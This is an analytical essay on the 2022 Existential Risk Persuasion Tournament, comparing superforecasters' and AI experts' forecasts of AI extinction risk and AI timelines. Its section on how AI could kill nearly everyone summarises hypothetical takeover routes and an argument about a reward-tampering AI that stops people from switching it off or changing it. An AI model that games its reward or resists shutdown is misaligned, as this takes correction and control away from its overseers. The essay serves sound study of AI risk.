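# The AI timeline gap and the extinction-risk gap in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

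## How the 2022 tournament was designed and who took part

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in artificial intelligence, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate and existential risk in general, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Both groups made forecasts on the same questions, debated them for four months and then gave their final forecasts.

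By the end of the tournament, the AI specialists thought AI-caused extinction by 2100 was roughly eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and they also expected powerful AI systems sooner. The difference in timing might explain the difference in perceived risk, since people who expect powerful AI early have more of the century left in which it could go wrong. Whether that explanation holds up depends a good deal on who took part, what the organisers asked, and what participants stood to gain by answering well.

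### Forecasts that come due in 2100

Forecasting tournaments depend on scoring forecasts, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who said 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who said 30% scores 0.49. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The score discourages exaggeration only if somebody eventually checks the answer.

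A forecast about whether humans will go extinct by 2100 can't be checked for decades. A prize due in 2100 won't motivate someone forecasting in 2022, and if humans do go extinct, there will be nobody left to pay.

Most earlier estimates of these risks were made without scoring. The best known were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal guesses, which he listed in a table in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, said that a literature search had found little else beyond a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly and a few policy reports. The definitions of AI risk in that literature ranged from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. Nobody had asked superforecasters such questions.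 In the summer of 2021, Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to have superforecasters and experts answer the same questions.

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock published the reasoning behind such a tournament in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They listed ten problems that the organisers would have to solve. The first, which shapes most of the others, is that questions that resolve quickly are often of doubtful relevance, while the questions people care about most resolve too late. They proposed asking both kinds. For the near term, they wanted clusters of early-warning indicators that could each be checked within a few years and were each linked to the long-run outcome. For the long term, they proposed "silver-standard" metrics, which measure how well a forecaster predicts the judgments of other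 good forecasters. They would then pair the two, a practice they called shadowing. Whenever forecasters answered a question that wouldn't resolve for years, they would also predict another team's answer, and the organisers could score that prediction within days.

They granted that predicting opinions feels less solid than predicting events, and asked readers to trust the silver metrics only where these reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that somebody can check. They also addressed the objection that long-range accuracy quickly falls to the level of chance. They replied that a tournament could be useful even if nobody can see as far as 2100, because policy adjusts in small steps and good updating over one to five years could guide those steps. That is a reasonable defence of running the tournament, but it does little to support any particular number for 2100.

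### The two groups

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with FRI, though some of FRI's other forum posts swap the figures for the two groups. FRI also ran a parallel survey of college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, who answered a subset of the questions.

The superforecasters got their name from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded in the 2010s. Tetlock's team in those tournaments, the Good Judgment Project, picked out the people who did best over a year or two on questions like who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would go. Their accuracy tends to persist from year to year, which is good evidence of skill rather than luck. But that evidence covers horizons of up to about two years, and nobody has yet been able to test them over decades.

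"Expert" was harder to define, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who had experience with AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and asked their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on. They also put out an open call offering $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled any disagreements after a group discussion.

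FRI wanted the number of experts in each field to roughly match the number of questions about it, so AI got more experts than climate change. Karger put the number of nuclear experts at "10ish". Twenty-three AI specialists answered a survey after the tournament, so at least that many took part. Some of the other experts worked on existential risk in general rather than one field. In FRI's results, the "domain experts" on AI questions are the AI specialists, while "all experts" includes everyone on the expert side. A median for the AI domain experts is therefore the middle answer of a couple of dozen people, or somewhat more.

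Many of the experts also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and attention into risks from AI. According to figures readers quoted in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people join the movement partly because they fear AI, and the tournament's organisers then recruit from it, the experts' median forecast will partly reflect who joined the movement.

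One commenter there suggested that self-selection might have affected the results. Long forecasting tournaments are normal for superforecasters but unusual for working scientists, so the scientists who sign up to debate human extinction with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas in general. The commenter proposed giving all the participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields whose time is worth about as much. This is a testable guess, and if it's right, some of the gap between the groups comes from temperament more than from knowledge of AI.

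There is some evidence that the experts weren't just repeating the effective altruism movement's figures. Another commenter noted that the nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, over five times Ord's 0.1%, even though Ord was estimating a broader kind of catastrophe. I wouldn't give this much weight, because the 42% covers all the experts together, and the nuclear specialists may have had fewer ties to the movement than average and the AI specialists more.

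Karger conceded most of the criticism. Recruitment was "somewhat ad hoc", some experts were associated with effective altruism, some were younger than the word "expert" suggests, and the whole group was a "convenience sample" of people willing to do a four-month project. Karger still saw reasons to want forecasts from these people, but would have preferred to start from a defined population, as Katja Grace's surveys at AI Impacts do by using a list of computer science authors. (Such surveys have a problem too, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply.) The XPT therefore compares two sets of volunteers, and we can't tell from its results how far the gap between them extends to AI researchers at large.

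### Four stages, and what the money rewarded

Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random share of 45 shorter-run questions on matters such as AI progress and the state of democracy. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, who used the results to model the dangers of faster science, counts 59 questions in all. The tournament then went through four stages:

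1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. The organisers formed teams of one type. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields. After discussion, each person could revise.
3. They merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. This was where the two camps first argued with each other, and people could revise again.
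4. Each merged team looked at the forecasts and arguments of the other teams and made its last changes.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The order of the stages suits an experiment on persuasion, because the first records what people thought before any contact and the second lets each camp prepare its best case before meeting the other side. Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts at every stage. Karger estimated that they wrote more than five million words in total, but few of them changed their minds.

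Participants had so many shorter-run questions to choose from that too few gave both an early and a late forecast on the same one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI therefore couldn't measure whether forecasts converged on those questions, including the ones on AI progress that bear on AI timelines, and reported only the final answers. In hindsight, Karger would have asked fewer of these questions.

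FRI set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on questions that resolve by 2024 or 2030, using a proper scoring rule once the answers were known. Participants' own forecasts on the longer-run questions about existential risk earned them nothing directly. The organisers also asked each participant to predict what the superforecasters and the domain experts would say, and paid for predictions that came close. Participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other people's forecasts well could earn bonuses. They had no one to persuade in the first stage, so in practice the bonuses gave them a reason to argue well only from the second stage on.

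The XPT's headline figures for AI extinction by 2100 are therefore the unpaid answers. FRI focused on them partly to allow comparison with earlier studies, which had also simply asked experts what they thought. The XPT was an incentivised tournament, but for 2100 the incentives applied to participants' guesses about each other's answers, so any effect on their own stated beliefs was indirect. Working hard on the paid question may have made people think harder about the unpaid one.

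Clancy writes that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details by the time it came. They described their team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". According to figures in the same thread, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

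Karger called the attrition a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but wasn't too worried about its effect on the overall risk forecasts. People had forecast independently before any discussion, and those who stayed barely changed their forecasts, so the final medians should be close to what the full group would have given. I think that's mostly right about the medians. Karger also thought the people who left wouldn't have updated much anyway, which is harder to support because nobody saw how the full four months of discussion would have affected them. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI dropped the long discussion and planned a survey of 100 experts.

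### Reciprocal scoring

The paid long-run questions used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two independent groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance between the prediction and that median.

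Suppose five people in group B put the chance of some event by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 8%. Their median, the middle value, is 0.5%. In group A, Dana predicts that B's median will be 0.4% and Eli predicts 3%. Dana is off by 0.1 percentage points, which squares to 0.01, and Eli is off by 2.5, which squares to 6.25. Dana wins the bigger prize and receives it this week.

The 2021 paper uses an example to show why this can tell us about the world and not just about group B. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win money only if all three answers match. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious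 modelling, Bob and Charlie can match Anna only by doing it too, which rules out the two lazier outcomes. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), described the result as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to pick it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, they settle on the most accurate answer.

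The example needs one more assumption, which is that people who do the work expect the others who do it to arrive at the same answer. Karger and colleagues also give a small model that shows what this assumption is doing. A forecaster does some research and comes away with a private estimate *s* of the true value. She cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which the organiser can raise by offering a larger prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

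*f* = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others' research is as unbiased as her own, both estimates equal *s*, so she submits *s*. A larger prize then only gives her a reason to do more research. If she instead thinks the others are alarmists whose average will exceed the truth by *b*, the same formula gives *f* = *s* + π*b*/(α + π), so a larger prize moves her forecast further from what she believes.

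Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their answer was to use forecasters with such good records that nobody would expect them to be biased. Another worry was that a forecaster with private information might leave it out, expecting the other side not to have it. They replied that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she may as well use it. They also suggested making contributions to team discussions visible to discourage laziness, and keeping team membership anonymous to discourage collusion.

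The answer about bias fits the XPT poorly because participants there predicted the forecasts of two groups that disagreed. When one group's median is eight times the other's, someone who predicts both correctly has shown a good understanding of what each group believes, but at most one of those predictions can also be the right answer about AI. FRI avoided the worst of this problem by collecting each person's own forecast separately, so nobody had to adjust their stated beliefs to win a prize. But the reciprocal score then mainly measures how well someone knows other people's views. Whether it also measures judgment about AI is an empirical question.

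There is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring works on short-run questions. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked people on the survey platform Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, with 1,284 people remaining after exclusions. One group competed for $100 prizes on Brier-style accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group was told that five winners would be drawn at random. The main measure of error was scaled by the spread in the control group, with lower scores being better. The median was −0.53 for people scored on the truth, −0.52 for people scored on the panel and −0.34 for the controls. The first two are statistically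 indistinguishable, and both beat the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the control condition.

So paying people to predict the forecasts of an accurate panel can be about as effective as paying them to predict the truth. The 17 superforecasters on this panel were more accurate than any other group on the main measure, so people who tried to match their forecasts were aiming near the right answer. Nobody knows whether either target group is near the right answer on AI extinction by 2100, and a four-week experiment on oil prices and the weather can't settle that.

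In the XPT, participants with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of risk from every source, but I think this is weak evidence at best that the lower estimates are better. Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small circle, and many of them have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know their friends' views. If superforecasters earn points for knowing that other superforecasters give low estimates, we should expect high scores and low estimates to go together.

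### What the risk questions asked

FRI spent about six months on definitions, and Karger said the definition of an AI-caused catastrophe ran to three pages. For the AI extinction question, participants estimated the chance that "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". They gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

The AI catastrophe question covered the same three dates but had a lower threshold, AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Clancy reprints the tournament's pathogen questions, which have the same structure with a threshold of 1%. Participants estimated the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, measured against the population at the start of that period.

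These definitions leave out some of what people fear from AI. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left a billion people alive, the extinction question would resolve as no. The catastrophe question could also resolve as no, if the deaths came slowly enough or there weren't many. So a forecaster could give a low probability on either question and still worry a good deal about AI. Because the extinction question sets its threshold at 5,000 survivors, the answer also depends partly on whether a disaster would reach every island and remote village, which even someone who expects terrible things from AI can doubt.

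Very small probabilities are also difficult to elicit. The 2022 proposal raised this problem and suggested that participants practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT "went with the standard approach" to eliciting them. In the parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but as a reader pointed out there, an effect that large could shrink a great deal and still matter.

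The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports the median for each group, which limits the effect of extreme answers. If five forecasters say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 50%, the mean is about 10%, nearly all of it from one person, while the median is 0.4%. On short-run questions that have since resolved, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

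A median hides how extreme the answers on either side of it are. In the example, it would stay at 0.4% if the most worried person went from 50% to 99%. FRI's confidence intervals around its medians show how precisely it has located the middle of a group, not how unsure each member is. Medians can also mislead readers who want to connect risk with timelines. A group might have a high median for extinction risk and an early median date for powerful AI, yet contain hardly anyone who holds both views, because some members gave the high risks and others the early dates. Checking whether the same people hold both views requires individual answers.

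## The extinction-risk forecasts of October 2022

When the forecasts closed, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports the medians for all three dates. In the table, the ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters', and the difference is in percentage points.

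| AI risk | Superforecasters (n=88) | AI experts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% (n=29) | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% (n=29) | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% (n=29) | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% (n=30) | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% (n=30) | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% (n=30) | 5.6 | 9.87 |

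The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the experts' is one in 5,000. The ratio between the two groups' medians shrinks as the deadline moves later, and at every date it is smaller for catastrophe than for extinction. The difference in percentage points grows with later deadlines because both groups give much higher probabilities for 2100 than for 2030.

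Karger told Rodriguez that the right measure depends on how someone uses the forecasts. If they multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause, the ratio matters, since eight times the probability means eight times the expected harm. If they want to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%, the level matters more, because the experts' 12% is well over that limit and the superforecasters' 2% is under it.

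We would expect the ratio between the two groups' forecasts to shrink over time if superforecasters place the danger later. Subtracting the 2050 medians from the 2100 medians puts about 92% of the superforecasters' extinction risk after 2050, compared with about 63% of the experts'. The experts still add 1.9 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, over five times the superforecasters' 0.35. But if superforecasters expect powerful AI later, that would also lower their figure for this period, so the calculation can't distinguish later timelines from a lower estimate of the danger.

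Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thinks an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone. For 2100, the estimates are fairly close, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so most of the disagreement about extinction by then is already present in the catastrophe forecasts. For 2030, the estimates are 1% and about 6%, so the groups also differ more on whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

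The experts' 3% is close to several earlier estimates that Hadshar lists. A conference survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, and the forecasting site Metaculus gave 1.9% for an AI disaster that kills more than 95% of people. Ord's 10% and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 5% cover a broader class of outcomes, including ones in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects. The superforecasters' estimate is towards the bottom of this range, though James Fodor's, which Hadshar also lists, is only 0.0005%.

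### Nuclear war, pathogens and asteroids

If experts gave higher numbers for every disaster, we couldn't learn much about AI from the gap on AI. These are the median forecasts for other risks by 2100, with AI repeated for comparison. The experts in each row are the specialists in that risk, except in the asteroid row.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
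| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Extinction from asteroids and other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |

In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute said that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, a comparison in percentage points. As ratios, the two extinction gaps for 2100 are nearly the same size, but they arise mainly at different steps. Superforecasters and the 13 nuclear experts were only a factor of two apart on nuclear catastrophe, and the rest of their gap comes from how likely they thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests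 that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun, than about the chance of a war. On AI, the groups already disagreed about whether there would be a catastrophe. The gap for extinction by 2030 is also much bigger for AI, with a ratio of 200 against 20 for nuclear war.

The pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament. FRI kept these questions out of the main event because its funders worried that the discussion could spread dangerous information. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters gave lower figures than the biology experts on everything except catastrophe from natural pathogens, where theirs were slightly higher.

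The hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens is far larger than the gap on AI, but the expert forecasts behind it are weak evidence. According to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the biology experts were 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. The post argues that their forecasts deserve little weight because the sample was small, the students hadn't finished their training, and FRI had picked people who already worried about existential risk. The last objection also applies to some of the AI experts.

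The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes. Karger thought this ruled out the idea that experts are just badly calibrated on small probabilities and therefore forecast too high for every risk. Forecasters have long records of asteroid impacts but no comparable record for AI, so the agreement doesn't show which group forecasts better without one.

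Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, a pattern the group medians don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the correlation high. Part of it could come from the difference between the groups, since the experts gave higher estimates on most of these topics. Karger has suggested another explanation, that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, some of the disagreement about AI extinction comes from that difference rather than from views about AI. Someone who expects governments to respond badly to a new danger has reason to worry about pathogens as well as AI, whatever they believe about the speed of AI progress.

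Experts outside AI also seem to have taken AI risk seriously. Across all the experts, the median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters. The nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear risk and the biology experts' 1% for biological risk leave most of that 6% unexplained, and AI is the obvious candidate for the rest. This is only suggestive, because FRI asked about total risk in a separate question and medians don't have to add up. The 15 general existential-risk specialists agreed more closely on AI extinction by 2100 than any other group, though their answers still differed by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred.

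### The spread inside each group

FRI published the individual forecasts, which vary enormously. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster's answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' answers, apart from two very low ones, ran fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Some AI experts gave lower probabilities than the median superforecaster, and some superforecasters gave higher ones than the median AI expert. For 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. They disagreed most about this date, the nearest one, where the two groups' medians are 200 times apart.

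Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and all kinds of experts. Seven forecasts were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. A forecast of zero means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which is hard to defend for any technology that doesn't exist yet. Grilo supposes these people meant "astronomically low", and left the zeros out of the averages.

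Grilo reports the results as a constant risk per year for 78 years. If that yearly risk is *a*, the chance of extinction over the whole period is 1 − (1 − *a*)⁷⁸. With this conversion, the lowest forecast above zero was about one in 100 billion and the highest was 92%. The 5th percentile was about one in a million, and the 95th percentile was 37%.

Because the forecasts are so far apart, their average depends heavily on the method used. Grilo's pooled median is about 1% by 2100. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* forecasts together and takes the *n*th root, is 0.43%. (The geometric mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%, so it averages the orders of magnitude.) The ordinary mean of the yearly risks gives about 9% over the period, although averaging the forecasts for 2100 directly would give somewhat less. Whose forecast we trust matters far more than how we average them, because the highest of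 these averages is only about 20 times the lowest, while the 95th percentile is hundreds of thousands of times the 5th.

Because Grilo combined everyone, these averages don't directly show how the gap between superforecasters and AI experts would change. Using means instead of medians would probably shrink the ratio between the groups, because a single high answer raises the superforecasters' mean more relative to their median. One answer of 50% adds 0.57 percentage points to the mean of 88 superforecasters, which is more than their median. The same answer adds 1.7 points to the mean of 29 experts, which is a bit over half of their median.

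Using means instead of medians would probably widen the gap in percentage points, because so many of the experts' answers were high. If their answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the median would be about 3%, as it actually was, and the mean would be about 14%. Using geometric means would probably widen the ratio, since they give a lot of weight to extremely low answers. A single answer of zero also makes a geometric mean zero, so someone would first have to decide how to handle the six superforecasters who gave that answer.

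The ordinary mean is nearly useless for the 2030 forecasts. One superforecaster's first-round estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 21.9%. That estimate alone would put the mean of 88 forecasts at about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the group's final median.

### The best reciprocal scorers

FRI also looked at the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted other participants' answers. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median forecast was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters in this fifth and 0.24% among the five AI experts. Both are far below the medians for their full groups, and the experts' median is slightly below that of superforecasters as a whole. The ratio of the expert median to the superforecaster median falls from 7.9 in the full groups to 2.7 among the best scorers. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the ratio among the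 best scorers is smaller still, with medians of 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

The gap doesn't narrow for extinction by 2050. The best-scoring superforecasters gave a median of 0.002% and the best-scoring experts gave 0.08%, a ratio of 40, about the same as for the full groups. There were only five of these experts, so their median is the third-highest forecast, and it could have changed a lot if one person's score had been different.

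These lower forecasts may not reflect better judgment about AI. People often assume that others think as they do, and the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. An expert who thinks extinction is 50% likely may guess too high for both groups and lose points, while one who already agrees more with the superforecasters would find the superforecasters' median easier to guess, without necessarily knowing more about AI. Later accuracy scores don't settle the question, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

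### How AI could kill nearly everyone

Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and FRI staff then identified the common ones. Some members wrote much more than others, and Karger warned Rodriguez that the summary also depends on how the researchers read millions of words. Apart from arguments about when powerful AI will arrive, most concerned whether it could kill people on this scale and whether it would have any reason to.

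The most common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be incredibly hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 people worldwide belong to uncontacted tribes. To bring the population below 5,000, an AI would have to track down people in jungles and on small islands who pose no threat to it. Another team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate even if it were at war with its human rivals.

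This is a good argument against scenarios in which an AI kills people in order to defeat them, but it's much weaker if people die as a side effect of something else. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. The AI wouldn't need to hunt down the islanders, because they breathe the same air as everyone else. But an AI that can re-engineer the atmosphere is far more powerful than one that can start a war, so a forecaster who doubts that such a system will exist this century can still give a very low probability of extinction.

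The difficulty of killing people in remote villages also can't explain most of the gap between the groups. It matters for extinction, but an AI could kill 10% of humanity without reaching those villages, and the experts' median probability for that was still 5.6 times the superforecasters'.

The worried forecasters listed engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanomachines and control of supply chains as possible causes of catastrophe. One team described a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a simulated test of launching nuclear weapons and then attempts a real launch. The sceptics replied that intelligence alone doesn't produce a working weapon. They argued that making a new pathogen takes many laboratory experiments, which are hard to run at scale without help from the people the weapon is meant to kill. They added that AI could also speed up the development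 of vaccines and other defences, although one sceptical team admitted that these would take time to produce in quantity.

Sceptics also expected people to fight back. A hostile AI would need chips, mines and robot factories before it could manage without humans, and the world's militaries would try to stop it from getting them. The strongest reply is that this period could be short. If an AI reaches roughly human ability and can then redesign itself, it may become much more capable before anyone understands what is happening. Some forecasters added that people might hand over control of important systems because doing so would be much more efficient. Others thought that people would see the danger and refuse, or that regulation would prevent it.

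The sceptics argued that an AI has no obvious reason to hate us. It might ignore people as we ignore ants, or find them useful, and there are far more resources in space than on Earth. The worried side answered that an AI doesn't need ill will to be dangerous. Suppose developers train a system to maximise a reward, and it finds that tampering with the reward signal is easier than doing the task. If people noticed, they would want to switch it off or change it. A system that understood this could protect its reward only by preventing them. This also weakens the point about space, because the people who could switch the system off are on Earth. But the argument assumes that training produces a system that pursues reward this single-mindedly, which was a large part of what the two sides disagreed about.

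The optimists thought that safety research would keep growing and that AI systems would help with it. The pessimists thought that it was falling behind AI development and that humanity might get only a few attempts to make AI safe. They also argued that one careless developer could be enough to cause extinction. This is perhaps their best argument against relying on most companies and governments to behave well, but it works only if a single bad system could overpower everyone else, including people with good AI systems.

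### Where participants would put extra money

Both groups still thought AI deserved more resources. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks yet. AI came first again, except among superforecasters after the tournament, who put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

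Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even if they thought nuclear risk should get more in total. The wording may also have mattered, because the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risks. Superforecasters rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, but only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because they had put AI first on the same question before the tournament.

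## The AI timeline forecasts of October 2022

The AI experts also expected powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did. How much sooner depends on the question, because the tournament's organisers asked about timelines in several ways. Participants forecast when an AI system would pass a set of tests, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and whether the world economy would ever grow explosively. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

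| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts | Gap between superforecasters and AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 (n=9) | 14 years |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% (n=5) | 9 times |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% (n=5) | 2.2 times |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% (n=5) | 1.2 times |
| World GDP grows by over 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% (n=5) | 9 times |

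Depending on the row, the two groups nearly agree or are as far apart as they were on extinction.

### One system that passes four tests

For the first question, participants forecast when developers would have trained and tested a single, publicly known AI system that can do all of the following:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.
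2. Answer questions well across many fields of expertise.
3. Do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

FRI calls such a system "advanced AI". Participants gave a middle estimate, plus early and late dates by which they thought the system had a 5% and a 95% chance of arriving. The median early and late dates were 2035 and 2120 for the superforecasters (32 to 34 people, depending on the estimate) and 2029 and 2100 for the nine AI experts. These ranges overlap for 65 years, so the 14-year gap between the groups' median middle estimates is small compared with both groups' uncertainty.

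Some of the dates were also late for reasons that had little to do with AI's capabilities. Forecasters expected systems to pass the second and third tests fairly early, but a single system had to pass all four. One team pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these skills. No system might pass all four until a much more capable one happened to have the skills, and its developers might not bother to test it on an old Atari game.

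The AI experts' forecasts weren't especially early by the standards of 2022. On the day the tournament closed, the median Metaculus forecast was 2028 for an easier set of tests and 2040 for a harder set that included some of the XPT's tests. Both XPT groups gave dates later than 2040.

### Asking what Bostrom would say

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. Naming him as the judge meant the organisers didn't have to define AGI, but forecasters had to guess his standards as well as the pace of AI progress. One team listed convincing Bostrom as a separate obstacle.

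Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered, depending on the year. The ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' falls from 9 for 2030 to 1.2 for 2100, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The superforecasters gave 74.8% for 2100, so the ratio would have been only about 1.3 even if the experts had been certain. But the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that Bostrom won't have affirmed AGI by 2100, about twice the experts' 13%. Both groups still thought AGI would probably arrive this century, and they disagreed much more about whether it would arrive in the first half.

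We can turn these probabilities into rough dates by drawing a straight line between each group's forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' line reaches 50% in about 2077 and the AI experts' in about 2055, a gap of 22 years. Each date is later than that group's date for advanced AI. Hadshar infers that the superforecasters saw the four tests as a lower bar than Bostrom's AGI.

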